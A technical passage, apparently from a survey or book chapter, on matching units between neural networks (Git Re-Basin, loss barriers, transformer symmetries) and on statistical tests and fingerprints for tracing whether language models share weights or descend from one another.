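Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed a way around this circularity. They wanted to merge separately trained networks, and for that they needed to reorder model B so that its weights came as close as possible to model A's. For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices $W_1, W_2, W_3$, they maximise

$$\langle W_1^A, P_1 W_1^B\rangle + \langle W_2^A, P_2 W_2^B P_1^\top\rangle + \langle W_3^A, W_3^B P_2^\top\rangle.$$

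The matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$ reorder the units within the two hidden layers, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights, so the ordering that gives the largest sum also gives the smallest L2 distance. Units with large weights count for more here than they do with cosines.

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard once there is more than one hidden layer, so no fast exact method is likely to exist. Their weight-matching algorithm is an approximation:

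1. Start with every unit in its original place.
2. Pick a hidden layer $\ell$ and keep the order of all the others fixed. Score every possible pair of units in that layer with the matrix
$$W_\ell^A P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^B,$$
whose first term compares incoming weights and whose second compares outgoing weights.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for that matrix, and reorder the layer accordingly.
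4. Go through the other layers in random order, and repeat the whole round until nothing changes.

The procedure has to stop, because each change raises the total and there are only finitely many orders. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 units it took 3 seconds. When Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network at random, the algorithm recovered the exact shuffle in three or four rounds.

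Weight matching can also stop at a wrong answer. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) gives a three-layer example in which the first hidden layer is already in the correct order, but weight matching still puts the second in the wrong order.

Their second method, activation matching, runs both models on the same $n$ inputs and records what each unit does. With the activations of one layer in matrices $Z^A$ and $Z^B$, which have a row for each unit and a column for each input, it solves

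$$P = \arg\min_P \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Z^A_{:,i}-P Z^B_{:,i}\|^2 .$$

This is a plain linear assignment problem, which one can solve separately for each layer. The third method searches for the order that gives the merged network the lowest loss, but it takes much more computation.

All three compare two models at a time. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that this is true of most permutation methods. With more than two models, the pairings may contradict each other. For example, unit 5 of A may match unit 8 of B, and unit 8 of B may match unit 2 of C, while a direct comparison of A with C pairs unit 5 with a different unit. *Latent States in Neural Networks* avoids this by matching all the models to one artificial average model, then recalculating the average and matching again.

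### The loss barrier

Ainsworth and colleagues judged a matching by what happens between the two models. Take a weighted average of the two sets of weights, vary the proportions from all A to all B, and measure the loss along the way. The loss barrier is

$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

A barrier of zero means that no mixture has a higher loss than the two originals have on average.

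The numbering of units can produce a barrier by itself. The two-unit network used earlier to show permutation symmetry computes the same function as its copy with the units swapped, and both output 1 for the input (3, 1). If we average their weights, both units have incoming weights (1, 0), bias −0.5 and outgoing weight 0.5, so the averaged network outputs $2\times0.5\times2.5=2.5$ instead. Matching removes the barrier by swapping the units back before averaging.

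For small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. Weight matching did the same for ResNets, a common kind of image classifier, on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On the larger ImageNet, it lowered the barrier by 67%, and the merged network classified 51% of images correctly. When Ainsworth and colleagues limited the algorithm to one round, accuracy was about 7%. The methods also failed on narrow networks and on networks early in training. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger loss of performance after merging than the original experiments found.

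These pairs of networks started from different random initialisations, so their matched units arose by convergence, and a low barrier after matching can't establish inheritance. By contrast, models that shared the early part of their training often have a low barrier without any matching.

A high barrier is weak evidence in the other direction too. The algorithm may have missed a better permutation, and two networks can do the same job with no permutation connecting them. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair that classify points by two conditions, $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. One network checks $x_1<0$ in its second layer and the other checks it in its first. Both classify perfectly, but matching within layers can never pair the units that check the same condition.

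### Heads and rotations

Transformers have more symmetries than permutation. Two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how strongly an attention head draws on each position, and only their product $W_Q W_K^\top$ affects the outcome. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q W_K^\top,$$

so one can change both matrices beyond recognition and leave the head's behaviour as it was. The same holds for $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what information the head carries over. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning the four matrices one by one can break a computation that they perform jointly.

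Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore match heads by the two products. For each pair of heads, one from A and one from B, they add the squared distances between the corresponding products, then solve a linear assignment problem for the layer. Some position encodings, which represent each word's position, restrict which $M$ are allowed, but comparing the products is valid with or without that restriction.

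The residual stream allows rotations. Many transformers normalise it with RMSNorm, which divides the list of numbers by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so one can rotate the whole stream and turn every neighbouring weight matrix to compensate. Theus and colleagues collect the weights that connect to the stream in matrices $R^A$ and $R^B$ and look for the rotation or reflection $O$ that minimises

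$$\|R^A-R^BO\|^2,$$

a task known as the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

RMSNorm also multiplies each position in the stream by its own learned gain. A rotation mixes positions with different gains, so it is a valid symmetry only after one moves the gains into the next layer's weights. Sweeney shows that if the gains stay in place and differ between positions, the only remaining symmetries of this kind are reordering the positions and flipping the sign of any of them. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the stream's values. Flipping only some of the signs would change that average, so a LayerNorm model allows reordering and flipping all the signs together.

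Sign flips can ruin a matching based on correlations. If position 17 in one model is the negative of position 203 in the other, their correlation is −1, so an algorithm that maximises the sum of correlations will avoid pairing them. Sweeney shuffled and sign-flipped the residual streams of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Matching on raw correlations recovered about half of the permutation, while matching on their absolute values recovered all of it.

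Mixture-of-experts models need matching at more than one level. Each layer has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each input to only some of them. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) first pairs the experts, using a description of each that doesn't depend on the order of its neurons, and then matches the neurons within each pair.

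Two studies tested how much these methods lower the barrier. Theus and colleagues trained small image and language transformers from separate initialisations. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) used public models, including the Pythia language models. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixtures. Li and Shen also tried adjusting both models instead of one.

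| Loss barrier after | Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2, books | Pythia-160M, Wikipedia text | Pythia-1B, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 4.35 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 | not reported | not reported |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching of both models | not reported | not reported | 0.18 | 0.23 |

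The loss is a logarithm, so a barrier of 4.35 means the worst mixture typically gives the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability that the original models gave it. Weight matching helped a lot in the small models, hardly helped in Pythia-160M, and made the result slightly worse in Pythia-1B.

The most useful result for questions about components comes from Theus and colleagues, who found that learned matching lowered the barrier from 1.57 to 0.41 while leaving the pairings of heads and feed-forward neurons essentially the same. The improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. Li and Shen also let the pairings vary, and none changed. The barrier is thus a poor measure of whether the right units are paired, since it can fall by about three quarters with almost no change in the pairings.

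### Weights or activations

A weight matrix gives the strength of a unit's connections, but not how the unit behaves on real text. Two units with similar incoming weights may rarely be active on the same inputs, because the layers before them differ. Activation matching compares behaviour directly. Rotating the residual stream and compensating in the weights also leaves a neuron's activations unchanged, so neurons can be matched without finding the rotation first. Zhu and colleagues use activations to match models whose layers have different widths, where the two lists of weights may differ in length.

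However, the choice of inputs matters. A neuron that responds to Finnish will look inactive on English text, and two unrelated neurons will correlate if the things they respond to tend to occur together. Sweeney needed at most 500 tokens to recover a known reordering exactly, but 36,000 to 99,000 tokens to get a stable matching between real descendants of one base. More information about behaviour also doesn't guarantee a better matching. In the small GPT-2 models, activation matching lowered the barrier much less than weight matching did.

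The two methods can also disagree for a good reason. The frozen head in the earlier example keeps its weights while its activations change, so the methods would disagree about it.

### Whole-layer scores

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a popular measure of similarity between layers that involves no pairing of units. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted. In its linear form,

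$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

By construction, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, so even the maximum score of 1 doesn't show that two layers match unit by unit. Suppose a base layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$. If a second layer has the same units in the opposite order, CKA is 1 and every unit has an exact counterpart. If the second layer's units are instead $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, CKA is still 1, but each unit correlates equally strongly (0.71 in absolute value) with both base units, so there is no sensible way to pair them.

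Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, add that such scores measure similarity, not the inheritance of weights. They prefer a quantity that comes from the weights and that reordering can't change. In a feed-forward block with incoming matrix $W_{in}$ and outgoing matrix $W_{out}$, reordering the hidden units by $P$ gives

$$(W_{out}P^\top)(P W_{in}) = W_{out}W_{in}.$$

Comparing these products requires no matching, but each product sums the contributions of all the hidden units, so, like CKA, it can't show which unit of the fine-tune corresponds to which unit of the base.

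### Pairings between unrelated models

A linear assignment algorithm returns a complete pairing for any table of numbers. Suppose fine-tuning had overwritten the third unit in the earlier example, and its cosine with base unit 3 had dropped from 0.8 to 0.05. The best pairing would still be 1 with 2, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3, but base unit 3 would get its partner only because the other two were taken. The similarity of each pair therefore matters as well as the total.

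Judging whether a similarity is high requires a null distribution, the range of similarities that unrelated models would give. Searching for the best match raises that range. For example, if 8,960 units each have 1,536 random incoming weights, two arbitrary units typically have a cosine of about 0.026 in magnitude, but a unit's best match among 8,960 candidates will have a cosine of about 0.1. Comparing that 0.1 with the 0.026 for arbitrary pairs would make random units look related.

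Random numbers are too lenient a standard, though, because training gives unrelated networks some structure in common. Thakur and Khoury found that in networks where each block adds its output to a running total, training tends to give the product $W_{out}W_{in}$ an unusually large component along the identity matrix, whatever the initialisation. A score that used only the strength of this component did worse than guessing at telling related models from unrelated ones. In small GPT-2 models with separate initialisations, the products had an average similarity of 0.027, which fell to 0.0015 after they removed the common component. They based their threshold on the scores of independently trained models with the same architecture, which is the right comparison group for a claim of inheritance.

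Zhu and colleagues prove that matching the units of two independently initialised models returns a uniformly random permutation, assuming that training treats all units alike. They build significance tests on this null distribution. Convergence can make the matched units much more alike without making them any more likely to have the same number in both models. In a random permutation of any length, an average of one unit is matched to the unit with the same number. The chance of ten or more such matches in a large layer is about one in nine million.

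In the three-unit example, one unit keeps its number, which is the average expected by chance. With so few units, no pairing could be surprising, since each of the six possible pairings has a one-in-six probability by chance. Evidence for inheritance would have to come from the cosines of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, and from how often unrelated models reach such values. The same is true of any fine-tune whose units somebody has shuffled, because shuffling makes the pairing random even though the model does descend from the base model.

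A pairing based on activations should also hold on inputs not used to find it. Sweeney tested this with models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. On new text, the full matching predicted one model's residual stream from the other's less accurately than a constant average would have. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of positions kept the same partner across different sets of prompts.

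## Common descent: testing whether two models share an initialisation

When two models are unrelated, matching their units pairs them in a random order, so an orderly pairing is evidence that the models are related. Zhu and colleagues built a family of statistical tests on this idea. The tests measure how improbable the correspondence between two models would be if they had separate origins, not how similar they are.

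### What counts as independent

The null hypothesis, which a small p-value counts against, is

$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2.$$

Two sets of weights are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Independence only makes sense for random quantities, and Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random. They treat everything else, even the random choices made during training, as part of a fixed training procedure $A$. If two developers draw their initial weights independently, their trained models are therefore independent too, however each developer trains.

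A second model trained on the same data from a different seed therefore counts as independent of the original. Zhu and colleagues say the same of a distilled model, which is trained to reproduce another model's outputs, as long as it has its own initialisation.

Conversely, two models with the same initialisation count as dependent even if they were trained on different data. Zhang and Goldstein tested this with four models of 291 million parameters, trained from two seeds on two datasets (general web text and mathematical text). They found a significant correspondence between the weights of models that shared a seed, but none between models that shared only their data. Two developers who happened to use the same code, architecture and seed could therefore produce dependent models even if neither copied anything.

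### Shuffled copies

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. To calculate it, one has to know what results unrelated models would give. The obvious way to find out is to train the first model again from many new initialisations, which nobody can afford for a large model. Zhu and colleagues get equivalent copies almost for free:

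1. Choose a score for the similarity of two models, such as the L2 distance with a minus sign, and calculate it for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of $\theta_1$ at random, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them, and calculate the score again. Do this $T$ times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that score at least as high as the original. If there are $k$, the p-value is $(k+1)/(T+1)$. (A random draw settles ties.)

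The justification rests on two assumptions from the discussion of matching. The first is that the initialisation makes every order of a layer's hidden units equally likely. The second is that training treats the units alike, so that $A(\pi(\theta_0))=\pi(A(\theta_0))$. A shuffled copy $\pi(\theta_1)$ is then exactly the model that training would have produced from the shuffled initialisation $\pi(\theta_0)$, which was as likely as the actual one.

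The original and its $T$ shuffled copies are exchangeable, meaning that without labels nobody could tell which one came from the training run. If $\theta_2$ is independent of $\theta_1$, comparing them with $\theta_2$ doesn't help. The original is therefore equally likely to take any of the $T+1$ places in the ranking, and it comes first with probability exactly $1/(T+1)$. This holds for any score, training data and model size. But if $\theta_2$ is a fine-tune of $\theta_1$, the two share an order of units that the shuffled copies have lost, so the original will normally come first.

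The argument requires no assumptions about $\theta_2$, so a developer who knows how she trained her own model can trust a low p-value even if she doesn't trust the supplier of the other model. But the test will miss a real relationship if the supplier fine-tuned her model and then shuffled its units.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, breaks the second assumption in its plain form because, once the random choices are fixed, training no longer treats units 5 and 6 the same way. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for randomised training. This version requires only that shuffling the initialisation shuffles the distribution of possible results.

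Exchangeability also explains why a distilled model can count as independent of its teacher, even though its weights depend on the teacher's outputs. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units doesn't change those outputs, so distilling from any shuffled copy would have produced the same student, and the p-value stays valid. The test detects a shared order of hidden units, which a model can inherit by copying another model's weights but not by training on its outputs.

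### From a matching to a p-value

With 99 shuffled copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and a p-value of one in a million would take about a million copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid the repetition with a score whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known in advance. They match the units of one layer by cosine similarity, using linear assignment, and then calculate how close the matching $\pi$ comes to leaving every unit with its own number. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

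$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(i-\pi(i))^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of units. The three-unit matching in the previous section swapped units 1 and 2 and left unit 3 in place. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so $r = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

To convert $r$ into a p-value, they calculate

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and look up the probability of a larger value in Student's $t$ distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom. For three units, a correlation of 0.5 is no evidence at all. Three of the six possible orders score 0.5 or more, so the true p-value is 1/2. (The formula gives 1/3, because it is an approximation meant for longer lists.)

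The same correlation is stronger evidence when the layer has more units. Under the null hypothesis, $r$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{h-1}$, which is about 0.011 for a layer of 8,960 units. A correlation of 0.5 would then be 47 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value below $10^{-500}$. Even $r=0.1$ gives a p-value of about $10^{-21}$, and we would expect roughly that correlation if a tenth of the units matched the unit with the same number in the other model and the rest matched at random. So a layer can have a tiny p-value even if fine-tuning replaced nine tenths of its units.

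Fisher's method combines the layers. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-values $p_1,\dots,p_L$ are independent, then

$$-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 give a combined value of about 0.017. The independence holds here because one can shuffle each layer's units separately. A combined p-value also can't tell us how many layers are related. If one layer out of 32 had a p-value of $10^{-300}$ and the other 31 looked like those of unrelated models, the combined value would still be around $10^{-259}$.

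### Llama models and their relatives

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, six of them base models and the rest fine-tunes. Of the 210 pairs, 69 had a common base. For each pair, they matched the feed-forward units once by their weights and once by their activations. For all 69 related pairs, both tests returned a p-value below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, about the smallest number a computer ordinarily handles. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. Llama 2 and Amber, for example, gave 0.36 by weights and 0.88 by activations.

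One of the related pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it through Code Llama. The test detected the relationship despite 750 billion further tokens of training, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself received. Comparing outputs would have been misleading here, because Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated model Amber did.

Raw distances between weights can also mislead. Earlier researchers reported that the L2 distance is sometimes larger between related models than between unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance but compared each pair with 99 shuffled copies of itself, and got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, for the related pairs they list with Llama 2. They suspect that this comparison corrects for differences in scale.

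They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, against Llama 2-70B, and the p-value was again below $2.2\times10^{-308}$. Llama 3.1-70B, which has the same architecture, gave a p-value of 0.57 against Llama 2-70B.

### Comparing two matchings

A shuffle after fine-tuning defeats these tests, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that doesn't rely on the original numbering. It uses a peculiarity of the feed-forward layers in Llama and many other recent models. Each hidden unit there has two lists of incoming weights, a gate list $g_i$ and an up list $u_i$, and its activation for an input $x$ is

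$$\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

The down projection then maps the activations back to the residual stream. Reordering the units without changing the model's output requires moving $g_i$ and $u_i$ together. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable in general.

They therefore match the units twice on a set of texts, once by the values of $g_i\cdot x$ and once by those of $u_i\cdot x$, and calculate the rank correlation between the two matchings. If somebody has shuffled the units of a fine-tuned model, both matchings recover the same shuffle, so they agree. In the three-unit example, two matchings that both swap units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1 with each other, although each has a correlation of only 0.5 with the original order.

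The robust test gave values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ for all 69 related pairs. Llama 2 and two of its fine-tunes were also disguised by rotating the residual stream, changing the normalisation gains and adjusting the neighbouring weights to keep the outputs the same. The test based on weights and numbering then returned values from 0.52 to 0.77, as it would for unrelated models, but the robust test still detected all three.

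But its output isn't a true p-value. Shuffling the first model's units shuffles both matchings in the same way and leaves their agreement unchanged, so shuffled copies no longer show how much agreement to expect between unrelated models. If two separately trained models each happened to form a unit with nearly the same gate and up weights, both matchings would pair those units. Enough such pairs would produce a high correlation without common descent. This kind of convergence can't cause a false positive in the test based on numbering.

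The evidence that it rarely makes the robust test give misleading results is empirical. Across the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were close to uniform, as p-values would be. In a harder trial, Zhu and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture and the same training data, which differed only in initialisation and data order. They made the comparison after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens.

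| Tokens | Numbering, by weights | Numbering, by activations | L2 distance with shuffled copies | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 18 billion | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

One value below 0.05 among sixteen is about what chance would produce, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that there were no false positives. But the robust test's values fall at every step. Four values would fall in order by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Still, 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training, so a pair of twins trained to the end would better test whether convergence eventually produces false positives.

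Models without gates need an extra step. For GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues trained a new gated layer to imitate the original feed-forward layer of each model and compared the imitations. The test gave a p-value of $3\times10^{-61}$ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its unrelated predecessor.

### Tracing single blocks

The robust test also works on individual pairs of blocks, even when the two models differ in size. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it and training what was left. The larger model has 32 blocks with 14,336 hidden units each, and the smaller has 28 blocks with 8,192. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one with every block of the other and counted a p-value below $10^{-4}$ as a match. Across the 896 comparisons, chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches on average.

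Every block of the 3B model matched exactly one block of the 8B model, in the original order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no counterpart, so Meta presumably dropped them. Within the first block, the matched units were spread across the original 14,336 units.

The result for Llama 3.2-1B was less complete, with 13 of its 16 blocks matching. From block 6 onward, the matches fell on every third block of the 8B model: 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. Blocks 12, 13 and 14 of the 1B model had no match. If the pattern continued, they came from blocks 24, 27 and 30, and later training changed them too much for the test to detect the relationship. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a component is new.

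Zhang and Goldstein's method can also trace layers. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B joined the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B to its last 24, and the method recovered this arrangement from the attention weights. Since Mistral-7B has 32 layers, the middle 16 each have two descendants in SOLAR, rather like the repeated vertebrae of one animal.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test based on weights and numbering to individual matrices in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model that contains some layers from Mistral-7B. They tested the embedding (the table of numbers that represents each token) and the parts of the first block.

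| Part | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding | $1.6\times10^{-16}$ |
| Attention, query | $6.2\times10^{-190}$ |
| Attention, key | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Attention, value | $1.6\times10^{-114}$ |
| Attention, output | 0.010 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward, up | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward, down | $6.0\times10^{-80}$ |

The embedding and most of the attention weights clearly correspond. The p-value of 0.010 for the attention output is weak evidence, since a table of eight tests would contain a value that low about 8% of the time by chance. The feed-forward layer is puzzling because its down matrix tests as shared but its gate and up matrices do not, so there is no single answer to whether the layer was inherited from Mistral.

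### Fingerprints in the weights

Other researchers look for a fingerprint, a short description of a model's weights that survives fine-tuning and differs between unrelated models. They usually want to catch developers who present somebody else's model as their own. *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential fingerprint called HuRef. It relies on the paper's observation that the direction of a model's weights, taken as one long vector, hardly changes once pretraining has converged.

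Shuffling the weights would change that direction, so the method uses products in which such changes cancel. One of them is

$$E\,W_Q W_K^\top E^\top,$$

where $E$ is the embedding. Rotating the residual stream turns $E$ into $ER$ and $W_Q$ into $R^\top W_Q$, and the two rotations cancel because $RR^\top$ is the identity. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef then converts the products into an image that people can compare by eye.

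Zhu and colleagues found a gap in this scheme. The products leave out the normalisation gains, so someone who rotates the stream, replaces the gains and compensates in the attention weights can change the products while keeping the model's outputs. For two fine-tunes of Llama 2, similarity to their base fell from 0.99 or 1.00 to between 0.03 and 0.16 after this treatment. Unrelated models scored between −0.01 and 0.13. This gap looks easy to close, because the changes cancel again if the product includes the gains. The more lasting objection is that HuRef has no null distribution from which to derive a threshold for its similarity score.

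Zhang and Goldstein's method does produce p-values. It starts from the embeddings of the tokens that two models have in common and finds the rotation $\tilde U$ that best carries one set onto the other. It then finds the permutation $P$ closest to that rotation and calculates the overlap $c=\mathrm{Tr}(P\tilde U^\top)$, which equals the width $n$ of the residual stream if $\tilde U$ is itself a permutation. For unrelated models they take $\tilde U$ to be a uniformly random rotation, which leads to the approximate bound

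$$p \le n!\; e^{-c^2/2}.$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for choosing the best of $n!$ permutations. With $n=896$, the bound is below 1 only when the overlap exceeds about 102.

The p-values from this formula can be as small as $10^{-20{,}000}$, but they are reliable only to the extent that the assumption about random rotations holds. Zhang and Goldstein prove that it holds for embeddings filled with independent Gaussian numbers, as in a fresh initialisation, and argue that training should preserve it. They acknowledge that the very common update rule AdamW doesn't treat all rotations alike, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It does treat all units alike, so this objection doesn't apply to the exact test of Zhu and colleagues. The problem seems small in practice for Zhang and Goldstein's test too. On LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models, their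 test classified every pair correctly, compared with 99.2% for HuRef and 89.2% for a method based on CKA.

Their noise experiment shows that a positive result implies little about function. They added random numbers, as large on average as the original values, to the embedding of Qwen3-0.6B. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the overlap was still 99.8% of its maximum.

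Several newer fingerprints use the singular values of weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, and rotations don't change them. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared over 110 pairs of public models. They found that the distribution of singular values separated independently trained models, but that telling apart models with a common base required the directions themselves. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) takes its fingerprint from the gate weights alone. It separated all 29 of its test pairs, but an adapted version of HuRef did too, so the benchmark was too easy to rank the two methods.

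Unrelated public models usually differ in data and training recipe as well as in origin, so a fingerprint may pick up those differences rather than origin. Thakur and Khoury ran a stricter comparison with small GPT-2 models that shared an architecture and a training text. They scored each method by the probability that a related pair looks more alike than an unrelated one. Cosine similarity of the weights scored 1.0, but the distance between singular values scored only 0.73. They attribute the weak result to the larger matrices in transformers. Models trained in the same way may also end up with similar singular values whatever their origin.

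*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses a model's outputs to link it to its random seed. An untrained transformer already favours certain tokens. Which ones depends on the seed, and traces of this bias persist through training. The signal is faint enough that the correlations for related and unrelated models can overlap substantially, so the method compares whole distributions of correlations, not just their averages.

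Many people who need such a test will have no training record to check its result against. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, name no parent. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, combines four published kinds of signal, and either gives a probability or abstains.

Other methods need no weights from the suspect model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) derives exact p-values from exchangeable copies, as Zhu and colleagues do, but one version needs only text from the suspect model. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs and applies even when the models share no weights. A positive result from either method can support a claim that one model influenced another, but not a claim that any component passed between them.

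### A layer trained to imitate another

The hardest case for a claim of inheritance comes from Zhu and colleagues' attempt to defeat their own robust test. They took Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced one of its feed-forward layers with a randomly initialised one twice as wide. They trained only the new layer, for 10,000 steps, to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. Then they compared the new layer with the corresponding layer in Llama 2, and repeated the experiment for each of the 32 layers.

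All 32 layers tested as dependent. The robust test gave a p-value of $10^{-174}$ or less for every layer except layer 31, where it gave about $10^{-26}$. The imitation of that layer was poor, with an error of 2.3, against 0.012 or less for the others.

None of the weights in these layers descend from Llama 2's weights. The likely explanation is that each unit computes a distinctive function, $\sigma(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$. If two sums of such terms agree on nearly all inputs, they probably contain nearly the same terms in a different order. Training a new layer to match the old one's outputs would then push its units' weights towards those of the old units. The weaker result for the failed imitation fits this explanation, as does the success of the GPT-2 comparison, which relied on imitation layers in both models.

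A test based on numbering should give the opposite result. The old layer's outputs don't reveal the order of its hidden units, so a new layer of the same width would contain similar units in a random order, and its p-value would be unremarkable. This result would fit Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence, under which a distilled model with its own initialisation is independent. They treat the positive results as correct because the model around the new layer does come from Llama 2, which is right for the model but doesn't settle whether the layer itself is inherited.

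Distilling a whole model doesn't seem to have the same effect. Thakur and Khoury included three distilled students among the unrelated pairs in their GPT-2 comparison, and their own method ranked all three below every true descendant. Three is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a model's final outputs constrain its inner units much less than one layer's outputs constrain that layer.

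Zhang and Goldstein ran a similar experiment on an embedding. They replaced the embedding of Qwen2.5-0.5B with one set to zero, for a different vocabulary, and continued training the whole model. After 1.6 billion tokens, 110 of the 896 positions in the residual stream matched their original numbers. After 4.8 billion, all of them did. (Their formula is so cautious that the early result was not significant under it, even though a random permutation leaves 110 or more positions in place with a probability below $10^{-178}$.) The original numbering returned because every other layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it, and those layers had kept the old order. No other layers fix the order of the hidden units in a single feed-forward layer.

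The retrained layer is not inherited if we judge by the history of its weights. Each weight started from a fresh random value $w_0$, so the layer has no common descent with the one in Llama 2. But the likeness isn't convergence either, because it did not arise independently. If the old layer had computed something else, the new one would have learned that instead.

The biological comparison supports calling a new layer inherited if it was trained on the old layer's outputs. Lankester regarded later stone axes as descendants of an earlier one when people had copied the pattern, although nobody makes a new axe out of an old one. Limbs don't pass physically from parent to offspring either. In both cases a causal link preserves the form, and training on the old layer's outputs is also such a link.

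The layer has new weights but a function copied from Llama 2, so whether it counts as inherited depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether Llama 2's training is responsible for what the layer computes should count it as inherited, but one who wants to know whether a particular weight, or damage to it, could have passed from Llama 2 should not.

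## Direction of descent and mixed ancestry

A very small p-value from an independence test is strong evidence that two models share part of their history, but it doesn't show which came first. The hypothesis $\theta_1 \perp \theta_2$ is symmetric, so we would expect to reject it if model 1 is the base of model 2, if model 2 is the base of model 1, or if both are fine-tunes of a third model. The possible origins of a shared component depend on which case holds. If both models have a head that copies chemical names and one model is the base of the other, the fine-tuned model may have inherited the head from its base. If both are fine-tunes of a third model, the head either existed in that model or formed separately in each.

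### Predicting the child from a candidate parent

In 2024 Yu and Wang, in *Neural Lineage*, started with an easier problem, in which the direction is already known. A researcher has a fine-tuned child and a list of candidate parents, and must pick the right one. Their first method uses a linear approximation of fine-tuning:

$$\bar f_p(x) = f_p(x) + \nabla_\theta f_p(x)\,(\theta_c-\theta_p).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_p(x)$ describes how the candidate's output changes with a small change in each weight. Multiplying it by the differences between the child's weights and the candidate's gives a prediction of the child's output. The researcher compares this prediction with the child's real output on the fine-tuning data and chooses the candidate whose prediction is closest.

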